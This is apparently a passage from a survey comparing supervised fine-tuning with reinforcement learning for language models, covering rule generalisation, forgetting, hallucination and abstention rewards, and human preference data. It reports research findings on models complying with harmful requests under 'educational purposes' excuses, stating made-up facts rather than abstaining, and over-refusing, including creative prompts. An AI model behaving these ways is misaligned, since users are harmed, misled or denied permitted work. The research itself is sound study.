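Training on varied rules with answers alone was enough when the new rule used familiar numbers, but it did almost nothing for the 11, 12 and 13 rule, which is the one Chu and colleagues tested. The Qwen model showed the same pattern, scoring 71% on the new rule with familiar numbers and 7% on the 11, 12 and 13 rule. So this rebuttal holds for SFT on worked solutions but only partly for SFT on answers alone. A model that has to produce the equation without working it out first may have learned which combinations of small numbers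 make 24, which is little help with a 13.

In Sokoban, a new rule only renames the four moves, so the model doesn't need any new calculation and only has to attend to which word means "up". Training on varied prompts with bare answers raised both models' scores from 0% to at least 84%. With traces but without varied prompts, the Llama model scored between 21% and 43%.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less reliable. Lin and colleagues took their traces from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, so the best SFT models learned from the results of reinforcement learning. Their own reinforcement learning run on the Llama model reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban, which suggests the run went badly. It still beat SFT on one hard test, hands of five cards, by 37% to 23%. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average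 score on the test conditions, which inflates all the scores.

### Training for longer

A model can also generalise by getting better at subjects it didn't train on. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT on mathematics helps with programming and science. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long reasoning traces from a larger model, keeping only traces that reached the right answer. One pass through the data took 80 steps. Earlier studies had often stopped around there, but Ren and colleagues continued for eight passes.

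| Training steps | Maths (MATH-500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

After one pass, the model appears to have learned narrowly. It improved a lot in maths and a little in programming and science, but got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it is better than the base model at everything in the table. The early dip coincided with very long responses. On the science questions, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 by step 20, then shrank to 9,000. The model seems to have picked up the length of the traces before it learned to use them.

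Repeating the same problems helped more than training on a wider variety. For the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave a score of 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over 20,000 problems gave 46.8%. Overtraining hurt performance mainly when the researchers doubled the number of passes and did not let the learning rate decay.

The quality of the targets mattered too. When Ren and colleagues replaced the traces with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even the maths score dropped slightly. Traces from Countdown, an arithmetic game with almost no mathematical content, raised MATH-500 to 91.5%. Those traces contain a lot of trial, error and checking, which is probably what transferred to MATH-500. Small models gained much less from the main dataset, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in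 the same way improved little or got worse on every benchmark.

Some unwanted behaviour also carried over. After SFT on the long traces, models complied with harmful requests more often, and their reasoning often included excuses such as "for educational purposes". An automatic detector found such excuses in 67% of the trained model's responses to harmful requests, up from 6% in the base model. The figure was 31% after training on the same solutions without the long traces.

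Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model and problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. The training method may not explain the whole difference, because SFT used a stronger model's solutions as training data and the researchers did not match total computation.

Jin and colleagues' results seem to support the opposite approach, a short run of SFT, because accuracy under the new rule soon peaked. The results probably differ because their model trained on one rule and short answers, so after the first few hundred steps it had little left to learn except the rule itself. Long traces take much more training to learn. A developer can find out which pattern applies by testing several checkpoints on inputs with changed rules, since accuracy on the original task rises in both cases.

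### What a model forgets

Learning a new task can also damage abilities a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is separate from whether the model can follow a changed rule, since it might adapt perfectly to a new interest rate and still become worse at writing Python.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Because more intensive training causes more forgetting under any method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that reached the same accuracy on the new task.

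Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only with substantial losses elsewhere, and in maths even a small gain came with a sharp drop in old abilities. SFT showed the same trade-off on models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so something else preserved the models' old abilities.

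The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's responses on the new task had moved from the starting model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with a KL divergence averaged over the starting model's responses. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a far weaker predictor.

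### Why on-policy training moves a model less

The image experiment illustrates the reason. A small network received an image of a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Suppose the network starts by giving each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04, so that it is right 80% of the time.

Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. Since the five even digits come up equally often, they gain equally, and the network ends near 0.2 for each. In one of the SFT runs, the label for every even digit was "0", so training moved all the probability to that one answer. Both networks are then always right, but they have moved very different distances. With the KL divergence that averages over the trained model's answers, the distances are

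reinforcement learning: −ln 0.8 = 0.22

SFT on the label "0": −ln 0.16 = 1.83

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. They also show that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct model available. Real neural networks don't meet those conditions exactly, so the proof explains why reinforcement learning tends towards that model but doesn't guarantee that it will reach it.

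Better targets reduced the forgetting, as expected if the targets cause it. When the researchers drew the image labels from the closest correct distribution, SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

They also checked whether the benefit came from penalising wrong answers, which reinforcement learning does and SFT doesn't. A version that trained only on the model's fresh correct samples forgot roughly as little as GRPO, while a method that penalised wrong answers from a fixed dataset forgot roughly as much as SFT. So the benefit came from training on the model's own samples.

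How recently the model wrote the samples also matters. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports severe forgetting after SFT on responses written by the starting model, which is surprising because correct responses from that model should be the closest targets to what it already produces. One possible explanation is that a fixed dataset has only a few samples per prompt, and repeated training on them teaches the model those particular strings. SFT on data collected during a reinforcement learning run reduced forgetting, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, in the main comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, reinforcement learning gained at least as much as SFT on the target tasks and forgot substantially less.

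On this account, on-policy training should have little advantage over SFT in limiting forgetting when only one output, such as "7", counts as correct. The closest correct distribution then puts all its probability on "7", and SFT on the label leads to the same distribution. The advantage should grow with the number of acceptable responses, which is larger when the target includes a reasoning trace or a full sentence. Shenfeld and colleagues used tasks with many acceptable outputs, so the prediction for bare labels remains untested.

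### Changes inside the model

Jin and colleagues looked for the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in the models' internals. They trained models on the card game with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. During the second stage, accuracy under the new rule recovered from 9.0% to 15.4% in the Llama model and from 17.1% to 19.7% in a Qwen model. Neither model exceeded its early peak during SFT. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restored what SFT had damaged. If SFT had gone on too long, the recovery was only partial, as Chu and colleagues had also found.

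They then used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split the models' weight matrices into directions and strengths. The strengths hardly changed in either stage of training, but the directions rotated. Restoring the earlier directions for the strongest 20% recovered 70% to 80% of the performance under the new rule. This is good evidence that the rotations caused the damage, but it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning repairs it, since the directions rotated by almost the same amount in both stages.

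In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on 47,000 maths problems with either SFT or GRPO. They then compared the models' features, which are recurring patterns in internal activity, using a tool that describes the activity of several models with one shared set of features. SFT created many features that the base model lacked and dropped many that it had, while GRPO mostly kept the base model's features. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B show a similar contrast.

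| Model | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (school science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| After SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After GRPO | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

The fall from 77.6% to 30.1% on common-sense questions could have causes other than the training method. The SFT model learned from a larger model's traces, while the GRPO model learned from its own. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times higher. Training lasted for only one pass through the data, and Ren and colleagues' model also did much worse at that point than it did later in training.

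Shi and colleagues also identified a small set of 16 features that seemed to control generalisation in this model. Switching them off in the GRPO model made between 20% and 44% of its answers wrong, depending on the benchmark, and boosting them in the base model corrected between 12% and 56%. However, they tested only questions that the GRPO model had answered correctly and the base model had got wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the GRPO model's score and raise the base model's. The experiment would be more convincing if it were compared with the same test on randomly chosen features.

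### When exact answers carry over

Most of these comparisons changed the training data along with the method.

| Comparison | What SFT copied | What reinforcement learning used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chu and colleagues | Expert answers under one rule | The model's own attempts, with feedback and retries |
| Lin and colleagues | Bare answers, or traces from a model trained with reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts, after brief SFT |
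| Ren and colleagues | A larger model's traces | The model's own attempts, with the same number of updates |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, main experiments on maths and science | Other companies' models' responses | The model's own attempts |
| Shi and colleagues | A larger model's traces | The model's own attempts, at a much lower learning rate |

The difference therefore comes largely from the data, although the slogan attributes it to the training method. The clearest evidence is from Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the difference in forgetting disappeared when they used SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage because it produces suitable data during training, while a developer using SFT has to get that data separately.

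For exact-answer tasks, varied data can be easy to get. The accounts department can write prompts with interest rates from 0.5% to 5% and have a program calculate the right label for each one. A model fine-tuned on bare answers should then handle a new rate within that range, provided it can do the sum without writing out steps. It probably won't handle a rate of 12%, for the same reason that varied rules didn't help with a king worth 13. For rates outside the range, the department needs worked solutions or reinforcement learning with a checker, and the same program can supply the correct answers for either.

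Forgetting matters less to this department than to a company building a general assistant. If the model only answers questions about invoices, it can get worse at school science without causing problems. But it still has to follow instructions, because the department will put the next policy change in the prompt.

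## Can training on correct answers teach a model to make things up?

Suppose the accounts department asks its model what year a new customer, Ortiz Ltd, started trading. The question has one right answer, which anyone can look up in the company register and record as a label. But the ledger doesn't give the year, so the model would have to have learned it in pretraining. After SFT on thousands of such questions with correct labels, the model may reply "2009" whether or not it has any basis for that answer.

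John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this objection to SFT in a talk in April 2023, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explained it in more detail in a post the same month. The objection challenges the claim that labels are enough, because the harm comes from training on correct labels.

### Three kinds of request

Goldberg (2023) wondered why anyone used reinforcement learning when imitation was simpler and worked well. Goldberg was not convinced by one common reason, that SFT penalises a model for wording a good answer differently from the demonstration. The better reason depends on the type of request. Text-grounded requests include a text that the answer should come from, such as the ledger. Knowledge-seeking requests, such as "What are common causes of flu?", rely on what the model retained from pretraining. Creative requests, such as writing a story, require the model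 to invent.

The objection concerns knowledge-seeking requests, such as a question asking for a founding year. The labeller who writes the answer doesn't know whether the model has already learned it. If it has, training teaches it to answer such questions from what it has learned. If it hasn't, it may memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good. It may also generalise and start stating specific years it has no information about, which is what Goldberg means by "supervised training teaches the model to lie".

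The Decoder, a news site, reports two examples from Schulman's talk. Training a model to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked the genre of Star Wars teaches it to use its knowledge, if its earlier training data covered the film. But if that data never mentioned the spin-off film about Han Solo, training the model to answer "Solo" teaches it to guess. Schulman expected the same problem in small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has learned more facts than they have. Goldberg adds that these models may also copy ChatGPT's refusals to questions they could have answered themselves.

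Suppose the training questions concern companies the model has never seen, and 4% of the labels are "2009", more than any other year. If the model can't tell the companies apart, SFT teaches it how often each label occurs, as it did for the documents marked "invoice" or "form". Greedy decoding then produces "2009" every time and is right 4% of the time. "I don't know" is never a label, so the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives it zero probability.

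A text-grounded task avoids this problem because the labeller can see the text the model has to answer from. If a page of the ledger is missing, the labeller can write "The ledger doesn't show this", and SFT can teach the model when to say so. With the founding year, whether the model should say "I don't know" depends on what it remembers, which the labeller can't see.

### Training on facts a model doesn't know

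Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the objection on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Using short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?", they first checked which answers the base model knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of examples and took the greedy answer and 16 random samples for each set, giving 170 answers per question. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown, which happened for 36% of the questions. They graded the rest by whether the greedy answer was always, sometimes or never right.

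They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when test accuracy usually peaked, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the unknown facts had done clear damage. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

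accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the whole dataset made up of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the facts in the dataset are unknown, learning them lowers the score by about four points. The measured fall was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one grade of fact at a time.

| Facts in the training data | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, at the peak | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
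| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Greedy answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

In the last row, a model trained for long enough only on correct answers to questions it couldn't already answer lost almost 40 points on facts it had known well. The best training data were facts the model partly knew, probably because they gave it practice at retrieving such facts.

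The harm also spread to other subjects. For instance, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make a model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis, as Schulman and Goldberg had predicted.

### Guessing or forgetting?

A rival explanation is that the new facts overwrite old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had reliably known. The smallest model's accuracy reached 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When trained only on known facts, it finished at 96%.

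The researchers then trained the model on the countries that invented places were supposedly in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had no prior information about either kind, so if the damage came from a general habit of guessing, both should have caused the same amount. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million invented names, but never by more than 4 with codes. Names that mixed real and random pieces caused a drop in between.

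Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from interference. The model represents "Bergadena" much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. This resembles how SFT makes models forget other skills, and a similar remedy works. When the researchers penalized the model for moving away from an earlier snapshot's output probabilities, the drop shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

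This undermines Gekhman and colleagues' interpretation more than it undermines the original objection. The model had known every test fact, so the experiment measured damage to existing knowledge, whereas Schulman and Goldberg were worried about what a model does when it never knew the answer.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. The researchers made three versions of a general instruction dataset for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, all with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The versions differed in whether the base model could recall the factual claims in the other 1,777 responses. After SFT, the researchers asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

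| Factual claims in the training responses | Refusals, out of 500 | Claims that Wikipedia supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All known to the base model | 214 | 51.8% |
| Half known | 13 | 39.5% |
| None known | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models had seen the same refusals, but only the one whose other training targets stayed within its knowledge refused often. The other two wrote biographies for almost everyone, and most of their claims were false, as the objection predicts. The responses with no known claims were also somewhat shorter, and this is one small model, but I expect neither explains a difference of 200 refusals.

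### When is it worth answering?

Pretraining also produces made-up facts, before SFT begins. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this happens even if every sentence in the training text is true. They prove that a model will write errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate at telling valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the other 364. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

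Later training could correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. RLVR with a right-or-wrong reward has the same effect, so switching from SFT to reinforcement learning doesn't by itself solve the problem.

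Goldberg suggested a graded reward, with a high score for a correct answer, a lower one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
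| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

At c = 3, a model gains 0.2 points on average by giving the founding year if its answer has an 80% chance of being right, but loses 0.6 points on average if the chance is 60%.

Telling a model the penalty isn't enough to make it follow this rule. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring in each prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But with scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

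### Training with a reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a penalty for wrong answers to training. It used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being correct is above 50%.

GRPO compares each response's reward with the average of its group. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, and the model gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.375, so "I don't know" gets a positive normalized advantage of 0.44, while the right answers get 1.60 and the wrong ones −0.73. If five answers are right and two are wrong, the average is +0.375 and training makes "I don't know" less likely. A right-or-wrong reward gives "I don't know" the same score as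 a wrong answer, so training makes it less likely whenever the group contains a right answer, and never makes it more likely.

The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over four sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
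| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT, with unknown answers relabelled "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

After SFT on correct answers, the model never said "I don't know" and gave fewer right answers than before. Training with the right-or-wrong reward also eliminated abstentions, but it raised accuracy. Goldberg argued that knowledge-seeking questions require reinforcement learning because made-up answers would eventually score badly. But that is true only if a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. With the three-way reward, which scores them this way, the model made less than half as many mistakes as the original and kept nearly all its right answers.

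Other experiments support this conclusion. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), reinforcement learning with a reward that penalised any factual error led Qwen3-8B to replace 20% to 50% of its wrong short answers with "I do not know", while keeping most of the correct ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

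Reinforcement learning can't reinforce abstaining if the model never says "I don't know", so Goldberg recommended some SFT on abstentions first. Schulman similarly expected SFT to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Reinforcement learning can also make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) reports that most of the groups that shape abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such groups a three-way reward always favours abstaining.

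### Teaching abstention with labels

A developer can also use SFT to teach a model to abstain, by testing what the model knows before writing the labels. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model, changing the labels for that half to "I don't know". At its peak, the model trained on the original labels got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. The model trained on the new labels got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer the other 41. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, the second model scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% through all 50 passes over the training data.

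SFT did less well in Wei and colleagues' comparison, where the Llama model lost many more right answers with relabelling than with the three-way reward. Part of the reason may be that they relabelled a question only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Under that rule, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of keeping its original label, although the three-way reward discourages answering when the chance of being right is below 50%. Using the same 50% threshold for the labels would be a fairer test, but it might not close the gap. A Qwen model trained on relabelled data had the opposite problem of answering too rarely. Its right answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%, while the three-way reward kept them at 18.6% with a similar number of mistakes.

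A long response can mix facts the model can recall with facts it can't, so each claim needs to be checked separately. Becker and colleagues had a stronger model split each training response into claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered every question twice. If the base model couldn't recall a claim consistently, the stronger model rewrote the response without it, or replaced the response with a refusal if too little remained. In biographies, 56.2% of claims were supported after SFT on the revised responses, compared with 36.0% after SFT on the originals.

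That improvement came largely from the model giving less information. Refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500, and the number of supported claims fell by half. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly creative writing prompts that didn't call for factual accuracy. The work has to be repeated for each base model, because the labels depend on what that model learned in pretraining.

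The accounts department could avoid most of this for the founding year by putting the register entry in the prompt, which makes the question text-grounded. This works as long as the text contains the answer. When Wei and colleagues gave their models retrieved documents, the Llama model trained with ordinary SFT still answered every question and was wrong 58.9% of the time. The three-way reward reduced that to 18.8%.

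### Do these remedies need human preferences?

Neither remedy needs people to compare responses. A checker can score the model's answer +1, 0 or −1 by comparing it with the year in the register, and probing uses the same reference. Someone still has to choose c, but it is a single number, like the weight on missing invoices in a list. The choice depends on the task, because a wrong bank account number is expensive while a wrong founding year in a letter is embarrassing.

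Comparisons may not help if the people making them can't tell which answer is true. Schulman warned that raters often lack the information to check a claim and that RLHF relies on "what sounds right", which can favour a persuasive mistake. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones after RLHF than before. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a similar result with a language model as the judge, where rewarding general quality raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

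Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its training. Between the SFT and DPO versions, refusals to write a biography rose from 9 to 200 out of 500, and the share of claims that were supported rose from 30.7% to 45.7%. On a broader set of topics, that share fell from 77.9% to 76.6%. Whether preference training teaches a model to hold back seems to depend on whether the preferred responses hold back.

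## Why were human comparisons needed for open-ended tasks?

A program can check a founding year against the company register, but it has no such record for deciding which of two replies to a customer is better. Still, people can write good replies and SFT can imitate them, so it isn't obvious that open-ended tasks like this one need human preferences, as people commonly argue.

Researchers have offered four explanations of why imitation falls short. First, training on a single target answer penalises other good answers. Second, people can recognise better answers than they can write. Third, demonstrations never show a model what to avoid. Fourth, a model trained on fixed text has to continue from its own mistakes when it generates its own. Each explanation has a weakness, and not all of them are reasons to collect human preferences.

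### One target, many good replies

If a demonstration opens with "Dear Ms Ortiz", SFT makes "Hello" less likely, although "Hello" would have been fine. A more serious form of the problem, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), is that the SFT loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. Suppose the reply should say that Ms Ortiz owes £450. A model evenly split between "Dear" and "Hello" has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and it has the same loss on the amount if it is evenly split between "£450" and "£540". Someone comparing two replies would probably ignore the greeting and reject the reply with the wrong amount.

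Stiennon and colleagues also measured how well likelihood tracks quality. They took pairs of summaries written by a model trained with RLHF and checked which summary in each pair had the higher probability under an SFT model. Labellers preferred that summary no more than half the time, which is no better than chance. A reward model's scores matched the labellers' preferences 62% of the time.

The penalty that supervised fine-tuning puts on other wordings is a weak argument for human comparisons, because it mostly averages out over many demonstrations and leaves the model with the labellers' own mix of greetings. Reward training is no better at protecting variety. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, scoring just 0.2 points higher than another greeting multiplies a greeting's relative odds by about 7.

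### Judging better work than one can write

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. For example, a clerk who writes stiff letters may still recognise a warm one. SFT on the clerk's letters trains the model to write as well as the clerk does, but if the model writes several letters and the clerk picks the best, training on those choices can teach it to write better letters than the clerk's own.

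Demonstrations can set a low standard, as news summaries show. A widely used dataset pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with reference summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference. Length explained part of this preference, but the three sentences remained slightly ahead after adjusting for it. A model that imitated the references perfectly would therefore do no better than one that copied those sentences. The researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, where the reference had lost by a wide margin. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, often because its author had written it for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, it included information that wasn't in the article.

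However, this criticism applies only to those references. A developer could hire better writers or give the same writers clearer instructions. Judges also often disagree with one another, and persuasive mistakes can mislead them.

The judge can also be a model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists language models' verdicts among the common forms of preference data, but warns that they may carry over the judging model's biases.

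### What demonstrations leave out

Goldberg was not convinced by the objection about wording but found a different argument more persuasive. When a model learns only from demonstrations, the demonstrator controls everything it sees and may carelessly leave out the example that would have ruled out a wrong idea. If every sample letter thanks the customer for paying promptly, the model may thank customers who are three months late. The demonstrations never correct this mistake, but the model can discover it by trying an answer and being told it is wrong.

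The same problem arises when some demonstrations are mediocre. Suppose that 60% of the department's sample replies are good and 40% are mediocre. SFT reproduces that split, so the model writes good replies 60% of the time. Now suppose a reward model gives 1 to a good reply and 0 to a mediocre one, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.5. At the optimum, each reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β):

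good: 0.6 × e^(1/0.5) = 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43

mediocre: 0.4 × e^(0/0.5) = 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

share of good replies = 4.43 / (4.43 + 0.40) = 92%

The share stops at 92% because raising it to 100% would add 0.08 to the average reward but 0.13 to the penalty.

| Weight of the KL penalty, β | Share of good replies |
| --- | --- |
| No reward training | 60% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 99% |

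*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this calculation as updating a belief. The SFT model's 60/40 split is the starting belief, and the reward is evidence that multiplies the odds of a good reply over a mediocre one by 7.39. The evidence has to be reliable, because if the reward model overrates mediocre replies and gives them a reward of 0.5, the share of good replies at β = 0.5 is 80% instead of 92%.

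A 60/40 split in the labels matters less for an exact-answer task, because a model that always gives its most likely answer gives the majority's label every time. This doesn't work for letters. Suppose a model writes good letters in 30 different wordings, each with a probability of 2%, and one mediocre stock letter with a probability of 40%. The stock letter is then the most likely reply. Reward training makes a good letter the most likely reply only if it multiplies that letter's odds relative to the stock letter by more than 20, which requires a β below about 0.33.

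*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula covers RLVR, so the department needs a way to tell good replies from mediocre ones. When researchers developed RLHF, human judgement was the most reliable way to do that for open-ended text.

The weak point of this argument is that a person who can tell the replies apart could delete the mediocre 40%. SFT on the rest would then aim for 100% good replies, without reinforcement learning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, similarly notes that a developer with preference data can fine-tune directly on the preferred responses. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), dropping bad examples makes training more stable, because a loss that lowers the probability of fixed bad examples can keep improving without limit while the model's performance collapses. But dropping them also tends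 to keep the model close to the data it learned from, so it makes less progress before it needs new samples.

### Continuing from its own mistakes

SFT gives the model no practice at continuing from its own text, a mismatch between training and use that researchers call exposure bias. For example, the model might write "we have not received your payment" to a customer who has paid. In the demonstrations, a demand for money always followed that phrase, so the model writes one too. No demonstration shows how to correct such a mistake halfway through a letter. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model wrote itself, including those that went wrong early.

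*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that small errors compound as a response gets longer. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length, because one early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured the mismatch in a small model that had learned to imitate a larger one. It used 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. For each response, it kept a running total of the difference between the two models' predictions at each token, first after the correct text and then after text the small model had written. The gap between the two totals widened with length. This confirms that the mismatch exists, but it doesn't show that errors compound, because the gap would widen even if the disadvantage were the same at every token.

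*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the claim that errors compound from token to token. The usual calculation multiplies the chances of getting each token right, which assumes errors are independent. But a language model can look back over its own text, and evidence suggests that error rates sometimes fall partway through a response. The success of majority voting also suggests errors don't accumulate uniformly. If they did, taking more samples would produce more failures instead of a more reliable answer.

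Even if exposure bias is serious, it is a reason to train on the model's own responses, but it doesn't justify asking people for preferences. If a checker existed for open-ended replies, its verdicts would work as well as human preferences.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues' main experiment used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, or "TL;DR". After filtering, the dataset had about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on these summaries. They then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, used these to train reward models, and ran PPO on models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

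The labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. The larger RLHF model did even better. Its summaries tended to be longer, which accounted for about a third of its lead over SFT, but after an adjustment for length the labellers still preferred them to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

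Labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, 20% from the SFT model of the same size, and 23% of those written by the Reddit posters. SFT had therefore come close to its training objective, which was to write about as well as the posters. The RLHF model did better by the labellers' standard, but it had been trained on that standard. Its higher score is a real achievement if the standard is the right one, but it doesn't show that SFT would have lost if the labellers had also written the demonstrations.

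Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this. Labellers had spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and a fair comparison would have required them to spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality ones, which the researchers considered prohibitively expensive.

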